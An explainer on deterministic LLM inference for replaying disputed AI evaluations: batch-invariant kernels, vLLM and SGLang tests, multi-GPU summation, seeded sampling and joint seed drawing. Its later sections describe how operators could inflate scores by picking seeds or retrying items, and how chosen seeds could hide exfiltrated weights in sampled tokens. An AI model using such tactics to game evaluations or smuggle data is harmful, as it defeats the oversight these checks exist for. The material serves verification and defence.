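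In the earlier three-digit example, the total changed from 1230 to 1240 when a second core added the two fours by itself. If the second core instead sent the fours one at a time, and the first core added each as it arrived, the total would stay at 1230, even though two cores had shared the work of producing the numbers. DeepSeek's kernels are far more complicated, but they also rely on the fact that several cores can share a calculation without changing the order in which its results are added.

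Sharing work like this requires the cores to exchange data while they calculate. DeepSeek's second kernel uses a feature of recent NVIDIA GPUs called distributed shared memory, which lets a group of cores read and write one another's fast local memory. The company describes the remaining overhead of batch-invariant decoding as negligible.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, with its own DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases. It still splits the sums in one multiplication because the output is only 24 columns wide, which leaves too little work for the cores when the batch is small. DeepSeek stores each partial total separately and adds them in a set order in a second kernel, so the same batch gives the same bits each time. To be batch-invariant, the multiplication would also have to divide its sums the same way at every batch size.

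### Choosing a kernel without looking at the batch

Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, a server's results can still depend on batch size if it uses one kernel for small batches and another for large ones. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that inference software normally bases this choice on the batch. FlashAttention-3, a popular attention library, sets the number of splits and the width of its tiles this way. When Xin and colleagues ran SGLang with its standard settings and changed only the load, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. At that rate, about 25 answers would change on the disputed 1,000-item test.

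The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang mostly solve this by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation. This makes them slower because the best kernel for a small batch is often a poor one for a large batch. Switching between kernels would be harmless if they produced identical bits, but programmers can't tell from the source code whether they do. In one mixture-of-experts model, Xin and colleagues found that 18 tuned configurations gave the same bits as the one SGLang uses in its deterministic mode. In another test, two tile widths for the same attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities.

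The Detent system keeps the faster kernels that are batch-invariant by themselves. It analyses the code that selects kernels, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can affect that choice, and holds those values constant while the server runs. An operator can tune the values beforehand for the expected traffic, but a checker would then need the same values for a replay.

vLLM has also relaxed its approach for some models on recent NVIDIA GPUs. Its batch-invariant mode can now vary the tile size with the batch, using a table of tuned settings. This is compatible with batch invariance only if all the settings for a layer add along K in the same order.

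Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect these faults because they allow for small rounding differences. Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. Batching was relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those were not batch-invariant. The researchers then added two checks to the agents' development process. One searches the code for places where the batch affects how a sum is split, and the other runs the same input in different batches and compares the output bits. The share of new kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%. Operators would still need to test AI-written kernels for batch invariance before using them in an evaluation that might be disputed.

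### Adoption in vLLM and SGLang

SGLang's developers added a deterministic mode within weeks of the Thinking Machines article. They adopted the Thinking Machines kernels for matrix multiplication and some smaller operations, and modified three attention libraries, fixing the split size in FlashInfer and Triton and turning splitting off in FlashAttention-3. LMSYS reports that in tests of 50 trials each on Qwen3-8B, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. At first the new mode worked only with dense models, not mixtures of experts.

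vLLM followed in the autumn. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a public task list opened in October, describes basic support built on the Thinking Machines article. AMD support was still on the wish list, as was speculative decoding, a technique in which the server drafts several tokens cheaply and then checks them with the full model. With version 0.11.1, vLLM extended batch invariance to more attention and mixture-of-experts kernels on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

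Much of this work was done for AI training, which also needs numbers to match. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers, and another calculates how likely the model was to give them and uses the result to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, they are in effect working with slightly different models, which can make training unstable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an early run in which the two programs matched bit for bit on a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. DeepSeek built its kernels partly for the same reason. Developers may therefore already have batch-invariant kernels when an evaluator asks for a replayable run.

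Both modes now run on chips from several makers. The table draws on vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's guide of the same name for Huawei hardware, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. The first of these still labels vLLM's feature as beta.

| Chip maker | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, which includes the A100 and its successors | Hopper and older GPUs use FlashAttention-3 by default; Blackwell uses FlashInfer or Triton |
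| AMD | Instinct GPUs of three generations | Triton by default; AMD's own attention kernels also work for some models on the MI350X and MI355X |
| Intel | GPUs that support Triton | Supported through a dedicated attention library |
| Huawei | Atlas A2, Atlas A3 and Ascend 950, with specially built operators | Supported through a dedicated attention library |

Batch invariance doesn't make different chips produce identical results, so a checker with Huawei chips still couldn't expect to reproduce a run from NVIDIA chips bit for bit.

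vLLM's developers have tested their mode on several dozen openly available models. These include DeepSeek-V3 and R1, several sizes of Qwen3, the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Other models may work, but neither DeepSeek-V4 nor the Qwen3-235B model from the Feynman experiment is on the list. SGLang's examples now include a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as well as dense ones.

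vLLM's list doesn't guarantee that a model's output will be identical under every condition. For one listed model, granite-swash-3b-a600m, the developers left out the test that compares decode with prefill. Qin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of both programs could still produce different logits when the server processed the same text differently.

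## Determinism across a whole serving system

A server with batch-invariant kernels can still process the same request in different ways. It may process a prompt whole or in chunks, and it may reuse a cached prefix or recompute it. When memory runs short, it may delete part of a request's KV cache and later rebuild it in a single prefill pass over tokens it first generated one at a time. Any of these differences can change the order in which the kernels add numbers.

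A checker can save time by giving the model the finished answer in one prefill pass and seeing whether the logits at each position lead to the recorded next token. But this is a bit-exact check only if prefill and decode produce identical logits for the same text, a property called prefill-decode equivalence.

### A definition for the whole server

Qin and colleagues define determinism by what the server outputs, without mentioning batches, chunks or caches. They fix a configuration W, which includes the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. At each output position i, the server produces logits ℓ_i and a token y_i. Suppose that two executions under W receive requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, and that they produce n and m tokens. The system is deterministic if, for every such pair,

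ℓ_i = ℓ′_i bit for bit, and y_i = y′_i, for every i ≤ min(n, m).

The sampler state is whatever the software carries from one random draw to the next, such as its place in the random-number sequence. The limit min(n, m) allows for a run that stopped early. If one run crashed after 300 tokens, both runs must agree on those 300.

Either request may arrive at an idle server or a busy one, with an empty cache or one that holds other people's prompts. If a system meets this definition, a checker can replay one answer without knowing how busy the server was or what it had cached. The definition is stricter than requiring identical text, because a difference in the logits counts as a failure even if all the tokens are the same.

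### Tests of vLLM and SGLang

The same researchers tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on a single NVIDIA H200, using Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B in BF16. They compared complete sets of logits in four experiments:

- Batch: they ran 32 prompts alone and in batches of 2, 4 and 8, in different orders.
- Chunks: they ran 18 prompts, the longest with 32,768 tokens, whole and in chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
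- Prefill and decode: after each of three prompts the server generated 128 tokens, and a separate copy of the program then read the same text in prefill.
- Prefix reuse: they ran 14 cases with an empty cache and again with some or all of the prompt already cached.

The table shows how many comparisons matched to the last bit in the programs' deterministic modes, with two attention libraries, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and Triton.

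| Model | Program and attention library | Batch | Chunks | Prefill and decode | Prefix reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, FA3 or Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
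| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test, while its ordinary mode matched in only 177 of the 296 batch comparisons and 53 of the 384 prefill-decode comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic configurations failed in every category. They still matched in more batch comparisons than the ordinary modes did. But with FA3, each program's ordinary mode matched in 5 prefill-decode comparisons, and its deterministic mode matched in no more than that.

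A checker can't tell from these figures how many answers would change in a real evaluation. The prompts were random sequences of tokens, with lengths chosen near the boundaries where the software changes its behaviour, and most differences in logits would not change a token. Gemma 3 is also not on vLLM's list of tested models. A checker could still verify transcripts bit for bit in a single prefill pass with Llama3.1-8B on vLLM, but not with Gemma3-4B on either program.

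### Causes of the mismatches

Some of Gemma3-4B's layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. Whether FA3 masks out older tokens depends on the length of the longest text in the batch. Suppose the window is 1,000 tokens. A 600-token request fits inside it, so FA3 uses a kernel without the mask if the request runs alone. If the request shares a batch with a 5,000-token text, FA3 uses the masking kernel for both. That kernel can divide the work into different tiles, which changes how it groups the additions, even though the short request still attends to the same 600 tokens.

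SGLang's decode phase similarly depends on the size of the table that maps tokens to their places in memory. A wider table can change which kernel the library uses, even if the cached tokens are the same.

SGLang's Triton code uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, so fixing how it splits the sums in decode does not make the two phases agree. This explains why that configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons on Llama3.1-8B while passing every batch test.

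In vLLM's Triton kernel, one cause is a step that protects against overflow. Exponentials of large scores can exceed what the number format can hold, so attention kernels subtract the largest score found so far, m, before they exponentiate:

output = Σ_j exp(s_j − m) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j − m)

In exact arithmetic the running maximum m cancels out, but with rounding a different m can give different bits. The kernel starts with m at minus infinity and can reset it to zero if it processes a tile in which the mask hides every token. If all the later scores are negative, m then stays at zero instead of moving to the largest of them. Whether the kernel processes such a tile depends on how the server divided the prompt.

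Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. A mode designed to make results independent of the batch can work as intended while results still vary with chunking or cache reuse. Their experiments explain only some of the mismatches in the table. An operator who expects a dispute would be safer running tests like these beforehand on the exact model and software, and turning off features that fail them.

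### Vosti's proof

Tests cannot rule out failures in untested cases, so Qin and colleagues proved that their own engine, Vosti, meets the definition. Vosti still batches requests, splits prompts and reuses cached prefixes. It fixes every kernel's settings at startup, and if it has no setting for an operation, it rejects the operation rather than searching for a setting.

The proof has two layers. The upper layer covers the engine, the part of the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. It treats each kernel K as a function f_K that depends only on one request's own input, and leaves open what arithmetic the kernel does. Its central claim concerns the KV cache. For a text t_1, …, t_p,

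cached value for token p = f_KV(W, t_1, …, t_p),

where f_KV gives the value that the model would compute for that token from an empty cache.

The claim holds when the server starts, because the cache is empty, and no later step can break it. Before Vosti reuses a cached prefix, it compares the actual tokens, since two different texts could share a hash. Kernels read only correct old values when they compute new ones, and Vosti writes the new values to places that no other request is using, so the old values stay correct too. A request's logits therefore depend only on its own text so far. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get the same first logits and so the same first token, so they have the same text at the next step, and so on. Verus, a tool for checking proofs about Rust programs, verified this argument.

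The lower layer shows that the real kernels behave like f_K. For attention, it compares a token processed within a long prefill with the same token processed in decode. The prefill may visit extra tiles that contain only later tokens, which the mask hides from the token being compared. Vosti's kernel leaves its running totals bit-for-bit unchanged when it processes these tiles, so they cannot have the effect seen in vLLM.

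Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the compiler, the GPU, the program that translates kernels for the verifier, and the link between the two layers. The proof also assumes that the values in attention are finite, which Vosti doesn't check at runtime. The proof covers only one fixed configuration, so it doesn't extend to another type of GPU or another compiler version.

Vosti produced matching results in all 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, or 5,488 in total. The largest model, Gemma4-31B, ran on one GPU, and Vosti doesn't yet support more than one. Extending such a proof is a lot of work, since Vosti's is already about 65,000 lines long for an engine of about 14,000. On the workloads tested, Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones.

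### Controlling the batch instead of the kernels

Most ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their inputs have the same shape. A server can therefore keep the order fixed by controlling the shapes, without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) takes this approach, processing each prompt by itself in prefill and padding every decode batch to a fixed size.

*BlockLock* lets prompts share a prefill pass. In one of its two modes, each request occupies a row of fixed width, padded to a multiple of 64 tokens, and stays in the same row when the other requests change. In tests on dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, the protected request's output always matched, while ordinary padded batching gave matching texts in 53% of comparisons. The guarantee holds only for a chosen batch size and row width, so a checker would have to use the same values.

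The BlockLock experiments also had a failure unrelated to batching. With one attention library on an H100, the same prompt produced different texts across several runs, even though it ran alone each time. At the 280th step, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. These are adjacent BF16 values, but the difference reversed the order of the two leading tokens. Turning off the library fixed the problem, which neither a fixed batch nor a full record of the other requests would have prevented.

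In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) let the server generate tokens in ordinary, changing batches and then correct them. The server periodically recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a separate pass that always has the same shape. Suppose it has generated three tokens and the second differs from the recomputed one. It keeps the first, replaces the second with the recomputed token, discards the third and continues from there. It also overwrites the cached keys and values with the recomputed ones, because they may differ even where the tokens agree. Gond and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model, and in one set of trials more than half of the requests needed no correction. The method suits an evaluator who shares a server, because only requests marked as deterministic go through the extra pass.

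### Adding numbers across several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, and tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices among them in two ways. If each GPU holds some of a matrix's columns, it computes complete sums for its own share of the outputs, and the server only has to put the shares side by side. If each GPU holds some of the rows, it computes only part of every sum. For C GPUs, the full product is then

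XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + … + X_CW_C

where GPU i computes X_iW_i. The GPUs add these partial results in an operation called an all-reduce, which also gives each of them the total. Servers use both kinds of split because a layer divided by columns leaves its outputs where a following layer divided by rows needs them. An ordinary transformer layer needs two all-reduces, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network that follows it.

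Ring all-reduce, a common method, splits the data into sections and starts the sum for each section at a different GPU. If three GPUs hold the numbers from the three-digit example, 1230, 4 and 4, the sum is 1230 when it starts at the first GPU and 1240 when it starts at the second. So a request's position in the batch can change its result, even if every kernel on every GPU is batch-invariant. This doesn't happen with two GPUs, because there is only one addition and a + b always equals b + a. LMSYS reported in September 2025 that SGLang's new mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs but not yet on more.

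Gond and colleagues list two replacements that add in a consistent order: a tree-shaped all-reduce with fixed settings, and a newer method that recent NVIDIA software supports on some hardware. vLLM's batch-invariant mode uses its own fixed-order all-reduce and turns off several faster ones. This fix doesn't yet cover tensors whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. vLLM may still switch methods for those tensors as the batch grows, though none of the models on its tested list has this problem.

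### Making results independent of the number of GPUs

A fixed all-reduce makes runs on eight GPUs agree with each other, but a checker with only four GPUs would still group the additions differently.

The solution in Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, is to add in pairs, always in the same pattern. For a sum with eight parts, the pattern is

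((p_1 + p_2) + (p_3 + p_4)) + ((p_5 + p_6) + (p_7 + p_8))

One GPU can compute the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one of the outer brackets. With four, each computes one of the inner pairs. The all-reduce then does the remaining additions in the pattern's order, so the result is the same bit for bit in every case. The researchers prove this for any power-of-two number of GPUs that share the parts equally. Besides their own matrix multiplication, they had to write their own all-reduce, because NVIDIA's tree method doesn't use a tree among the GPUs inside one machine.

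They tested four dense models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, with fixed random seeds. Most of the models ran in 12 set-ups, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. Across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, Qwen3-8B produced 12 different answers per problem with ordinary kernels, an average of 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and exactly one with the new method. The 7.87 average is close to the eight that would be expected from the ring all-reduce: one answer on a single GPU, one on two GPUs, and three each on four and eight GPUs, where the answer still varied with batch size. With the new method, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, also gave one answer per problem across its nine set-ups.

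The experiment also depended on how the rest of the server behaved. Zhang and colleagues turned off prefix caching, but their version of vLLM didn't let them turn off chunking. When memory was tight, even repeated runs of the same set-up could differ, so for Qwen3-32B on two of the smaller GPUs, they had to process one request at a time.

*CertiSum* (2026), a system for a 4-bit number format, achieved a similar result on AMD's MI350X. Qwen3-8B answered 32 questions one at a time on one GPU, in batches of four on one GPU, and in batches of four with the model split across four GPUs. The answers and token probabilities were bit-identical in all three setups. An ordinary deterministic BF16 method gave exactly the same results when rerun in the same setup, but 3 answers differed with batching and 7 differed when the model was also split across four GPUs.

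Pipeline parallelism is easier because it places whole layers on different GPUs and passes results between them without splitting any sum. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested it with Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s, and found that the number of pipeline stages did not change the output. A checker with different equipment could therefore use a different number of stages, but would have to keep the operator's tensor-parallel split unless both used kernels like Zhang's.

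### Mixture-of-experts models on a server

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the server groups the tokens routed to each expert into a smaller batch, whose size depends on the content of the other requests. With 64 tokens and 8 experts, one expert might receive 3 tokens in one run and 12 in the next. Padding the full batch to 64 tokens would not prevent this, so each expert needs batch-invariant kernels or its own fixed-size batch.

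The server must then return each token's results to the right place and add up the outputs of that token's experts in a fixed order. Experts often sit on different GPUs, whose results may arrive in any order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version of this problem in training, where several GPUs wrote to the same area of memory and the position of their data depended on the timing of the writes. DeepSeek's engineers fixed the token order beforehand and gave the GPUs separate areas to write to.

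DeepSeek-V4 also uses a fixed function of the token's identity to choose the experts in its first few mixture-of-experts layers, so rounding cannot change those choices. Rounding can still affect the learned routers in later layers. Qin and colleagues say that extending their proof to such models would require routing that doesn't depend on the batch, and proofs that tokens keep their identity when the server regroups them and that the server always adds expert outputs in the same order.

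Whether an expert runs on the CPU or the GPU can also change the output. Some servers keep part of a model on the CPU because it doesn't all fit in GPU memory, and the two kinds of chip round intermediate results differently. *IsoMoE* (2026) points out that neither batch-invariant kernels nor existing methods for matching different hardware deal with this. A replay would need to run each expert on the same kind of chip as the original run, or use kernels that give the same bits on both.

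### Evidence from the largest models

Among these systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the largest model with a published claim of batch invariance. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its developer, DeepSeek, says the kernels are batch-invariant from end to end, but batch invariance is only part of the system-level definition of determinism. For example, DeepSeek's servers also reuse cached prefixes from disk, which would need a separate test.

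vLLM has extended batch invariance to large mixture-of-experts models on several GPUs. Its tests, which other developers can inspect and repeat, cover models such as DeepSeek-R1. Its public task list includes work on running R1 across eight GPUs in batch-invariant mode, and its guide for Huawei chips adds Qwen3-235B. However, the task list classes support for prefix caching as "nice to have".

The stricter results come from much smaller systems. Vosti's proof covers dense models on one GPU, and the largest model Zhang and colleagues tested was a dense model with 32 billion parameters. None of these projects has shown bit-identical logits for a large mixture-of-experts model while varying the batch, chunks, cached prefixes and number of GPUs. No public results of this kind appear to exist for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a state that challenged an evaluation of one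 of them would first have to ask the developer to show that the serving system can reproduce its outputs exactly.

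## Making random sampling repeatable

A server that reproduces every logit exactly will still give different answers if it draws tokens at random each time. Greedy decoding avoids the random draws, but many evaluators sample at a temperature above zero because people mostly use models that way. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that if evaluators test only at temperature zero, a company could cheat by running the advertised model at that setting and a degraded one at all others.

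Sampling can also reveal rare behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request one time in 100, greedy decoding will probably show only a refusal, however often the evaluator repeats the request. A hundred sampled answers have a 63% chance of including at least one that complies.

A replay can reproduce the random numbers used in sampling, because a computer's random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The software combines these numbers with the logits to choose each token, so the choice is repeatable only if the logits are too.

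### Gumbel-max sampling

Most modern inference programs, including vLLM, combine the two with a method called Gumbel-max sampling, named after the distribution of its random noise. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. Filter the candidates. Top-k filtering keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p filtering keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p.
2. Use the seed to draw a number u_i between 0 and 1 for each token i, and convert it to noise, g_i = −ln(−ln u_i).
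3. Multiply the noise by the temperature and add it to the token's logit, which gives z_i + T × g_i.
4. Choose the token with the largest sum.

Here is an example with three tokens left after filtering and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | u | Noise | Sum | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.405 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 47.0% |
| Second | 1.9 | 0.477 | 0.30 | 2.20 | 42.5% |
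| Third | 0.5 | 0.295 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 10.5% |

The second token wins by 0.10, even though the first has a higher logit. If the checker uses the same seed and gets the same logits, the second token wins again.

With fresh noise each time, Gumbel-max sampling would choose each token with exactly the probability given by the usual sampling formula. It is mathematically equivalent to waiting at a stop served by several bus lines, one for each token, and taking the first bus that arrives. If the buses on three lines arrive at random, at average rates of e^2.0 = 7.39, e^1.9 = 6.69 and e^0.5 = 1.65 an hour, the chance that the first bus is from the second line is 6.69 / 15.72, or 42.5%.

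The checker also needs the exact temperature. With the same noise and a temperature of 0.4, the sums would be 2.04, 2.02 and 0.42, so the sampler would select the first token.

Rounding can also change the winner. In the example, it would have to shift the gap between the first two logits by more than 0.10. Neighbouring BF16 values near 2 are less than 0.02 apart, so one rounding step wouldn't be enough. But logits are often larger, and larger BF16 values are spaced further apart. The two logits in the BlockLock failure, 24.5 and 24.625, were neighbouring values 0.125 apart. A shift of 0.125 in the first token's favour would make it win in the example.

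Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the operator and the checker used the same seed. That is still far from bit-exact replay, because if each token independently had a 99% chance of matching, only about 5% of 300-token answers would match throughout. Rounding can also change whether a token passes a filter. In the honest vLLM runs, up to 0.12% of the chosen tokens fell outside the filters when the researchers recomputed the logits.

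Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem with OpenAI's commercial API in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They requested thousands of completions with fixed seeds, and the outputs still diverged at a small number of token positions.

Some programs, including Ollama and Hugging Face's library, instead lay the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a single random number and choose the token whose segment contains it. In the example, the first token's segment would run from 0 to 0.470 and the second's from 0.470 to 0.895. Both methods give each token the same probability, but they can choose different tokens from the same seed and logits, so a checker has to use the same sampling method as the operator.

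### Noise for each request and position

A shared random-number generator can make a request's output depend on the rest of its batch even when its logits don't. Suppose requests A and B share a generator, and each needs three random numbers per token. A takes the first three numbers and B the next three. If the replay runs B alone, B gets the numbers that A got originally, and its answer may change.

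Giving each request its own generator solves this, as long as the operator and the checker draw the same number of random values at every step. Rinberg and colleagues describe one way they can differ. If top-p filtering leaves only one candidate, Ollama chooses it without drawing a random value. A checker whose software draws one anyway will be one value ahead in the sequence for the rest of the answer.

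A more robust design computes the noise for each token from a hash of the seed and the token's position. The noise for token 500 then doesn't depend on how many random numbers the software drew for the first 499. The checker can also compute the noise for all positions at once, which suits a replay that processes the finished answer in a single prefill pass.

Each test item also needs its own seed. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice test with single letters. If every item uses the same seed, the letters A to D get the same noise on every question. Noise that happens to favour C will then push the model towards C throughout the test. The errors no longer average out across items, so the score depends more on the choice of seed.

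### Seeds in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM gives a request its own generator if the user supplies a seed with it. Requests without a seed normally share a generator. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that the program also has a global seed, which is 0 unless the operator changes it. This makes the shared sequence start in the same place each time, but doesn't reserve particular numbers for particular requests.

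An unseeded request's output can also depend on whether another request in the same batch has a seed. On NVIDIA GPUs, vLLM normally uses a fast sampler from the FlashInfer library for top-k and top-p sampling. That sampler doesn't support separate generators in vLLM, so a single seeded request makes vLLM switch the whole batch to its own slower sampler. According to a comment in the code, the two samplers are statistically equivalent but don't necessarily choose the same tokens. Seeded requests always use the slower sampler, so the switch doesn't affect them.

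An operator who wants a replayable run on vLLM should give every request a seed and turn on batch-invariant mode. vLLM's guide to that mode demonstrates this at a temperature of 0.7, but its offline example gives three prompts the same seed, 42. An evaluator who copied it for a whole test would use the same noise on every item. Even with these settings, vLLM guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. One reason is that its CPU and GPU samplers generate noise differently, so the same seed can produce different tokens on each.

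SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request. According to LMSYS, the results of PyTorch's standard sampling function can vary with batching, so SGLang's developers replaced it with one that takes Gumbel noise from a seeded hash. The same logits and seed then always give the same token.

Other settings can change the logits before the software adds the noise. vLLM first converts them to FP32, then removes any tokens or words the user has ruled out, and finally applies any minimum length, biases towards particular tokens and penalties for repetition. A checker has to apply the same adjustments in the same order.

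### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding adds a second model to the replay, the small draft model that proposes tokens for the full model to check. In a common version, the software accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, q / p)

where p is the draft model's probability for that token and q is the full model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the full model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one bonus token from the full model.

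Suppose the draft model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" 40%, while the full model gives them 45% and 55%. The software accepts a proposed "yes" three times in four, and otherwise replaces it with "no". It always accepts a proposed "no". "Yes" therefore appears 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the time, the same as with the full model alone.

Speculative decoding samples tokens with the right probabilities, but the token chosen in a given run depends on the draft model's proposals and on several random draws. A bit-exact replay requires the same draft model, and that model's logits must be repeatable too. It also requires the same number of proposals in each round, because changing that number can turn a bonus token into a proposed one, and the two use different random draws.

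Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the server record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or a bonus. The checker would then run both models over the finished text and repeat the recorded kind of draw at each position. They haven't tested this, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own rules.

Some versions of speculative decoding are easier to replay because they accept a draft model's proposed token only if the full model would have chosen the same one. If the sampling noise depends only on the seed and the token's position, the draft model affects the speed but not the text, so the checker can ignore it. The full model must still produce the same logits whether it processes several tokens together or one at a time. If the server doesn't do this, the operator can turn off speculative decoding for the evaluation.

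### Choosing a convenient seed

Repeatable sampling gives a dishonest operator a new way to inflate a score, because a favourable seed will produce the same high score on every replay. Suppose the disputed evaluation, with its reported score of 62%, has a true average of 57%. Keeping the best of 20 seeds could add nearly 3 points, and keeping the best of 1,000 could add about 5, enough to report 62%.

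Choosing a separate seed for each item can raise the score with far less computation. Suppose the model always solves 400 of the 1,000 items, solves another 340 half the time and never solves the remaining 260. Its average score is 57%, and in a typical run it gets 430 items wrong, 170 of them through bad luck. If the operator retries each wrong item once with a new seed and keeps any correct answer, this adds about 85 correct answers and raises the score to 65.5%.

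Every transcript would come from the right model with the recorded seed, so all 1,000 would pass a bit-exact replay. An operator who wanted a low score could use the same trick on the correct answers.

Rinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion while studying how an attacker could smuggle a model's weights out through its answers. Someone who can choose the seeds can hide a message in the sampled tokens without making any token look unusual. They therefore require a trusted source of randomness, seeds tied to particular requests, and a limited, auditable number of retries.

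An operator who knows the seed in advance, for example because everyone has agreed to use 0, can make small changes to the prompt until the score is favorable. Letting the checker choose the seed prevents this only if the operator has already committed to everything else. A checker with access to the model could also search for a seed that gives a bad score.

### Drawing the seed jointly

The two parties can instead create the seed together, using a procedure that cryptographers call coin flipping:

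1. The operator commits to the weights, questions, software, settings and grading rules by publishing their hashes.
2. The operator and the checker each choose a random 256-bit number in secret. Each publishes a hash of its own name and number together.
3. Once both hashes are public, the parties reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. They compare the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the master seed.
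5. For each attempt at each item, they hash the master seed with the item and attempt numbers to get a separate seed.

A single-digit example shows why neither party can steer the result. The operator commits to 7 and the checker to 5, and they use the last digit of the sum, which is 2. When the operator chose 7, the checker's digit could have been anything from 0 to 9, and each would have given a different result. If the checker chose at random, all ten results were equally likely whatever the operator did. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the result is random as long as at least one party is honest.

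One party has to reveal its number first, so without the commitments, a checker who heard the operator say 7 and wanted a result of 3 could answer 6. Because of its commitment, the checker has to reveal 5, the number that matches its published hash.

Including the names in the hashes stops the checker from reusing the operator's hash, because the copy wouldn't match the checker's name. Without the names, the checker could publish a copy of the operator's hash, wait for the operator to reveal its number and then reveal the same one. Two identical numbers always give a master seed of zero, a seed the checker could have tested in advance.

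The party that reveals second still has an advantage, because it learns the master seed first and can refuse to reveal its own number if it dislikes the result. An operator in that position could privately run the test, claim to have lost its number and ask for another draw. The operator should therefore reveal first, especially if the checker doesn't have the weights and so can't predict the score. If either party refuses to reveal its number, the refusal should count against that party instead of automatically leading to a new draw. The parties also need a rule against discarding whole runs, since each new run with a new joint seed is another chance at a good score.

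Prompts can't be fixed in advance when an inspectorate's AI agents write them during the evaluation. Once the operator knows the master seed, it can work out the noise for the next answer and reword the prompt until that noise gives the answer it wants. Rinberg and colleagues describe a stronger design that could prevent this. It computes the noise from a secret key, the seed and all the text so far. A trusted system holds the key and supplies the noise for one token at a time, so the operator can't test a new wording without making a request that the system can log. Releasing the key after the evaluation would let the checker recompute the noise. Rinberg and colleagues expect the extra cryptography to take little time compared with running the model.

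## What must be recorded to repeat a run

Even with a jointly drawn seed and repeatable arithmetic, a checker can repeat a run only if the operator has kept a replay record of everything that could have changed an output. Verma describes two levels of detail for this record. A manifest identifies the model, software, hardware, settings and scoring rules, so that someone else can run the test under the same conditions. A replay bundle adds the prompts and outputs, the batch and cache histories, the random-number states and a copy of the software environment.

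Exact replay requires the bundle, because a manifest identifies much of its material only by hash. A checker can use a prompt's hash to test whether a given prompt is the original, but can't recover the original from the hash.

Verma advises operators to create the record before launch and add hashes of the outputs when the run ends, since a record pieced together later can omit the setting that mattered. According to an October 2026 commentary in SC Media, a firm that tests AI systems may discover a fault only after the logs have expired and a different team has taken over the test software, with no note of which runs used the faulty configuration.

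### The model and its input

The record should start with a hash of every weight file. A name such as "Qwen3-8B" isn't enough, because people use it for both the original weights and compressed copies, and the files behind a download link can change. Verma would have software reject any record that relies on a changeable label such as "main", which usually points to the latest version. If the checker loads the wrong weights, nearly every logit can differ, making an innocent mix-up look like a swapped model.

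The record needs a separate entry for the tokenizer, because one version might keep "unsafe" as a single token while another splits it into "un" and "safe", giving the model different input for the same text. The chat template, the standard wording that software puts around each message, can also change without anyone noticing, as the Llama 3.2 template did when it inserted the current date. The operator can avoid both problems by storing the exact token sequence given to the model. The checker still needs the original text and the tokenizer to confirm that those tokens came from the agreed question.

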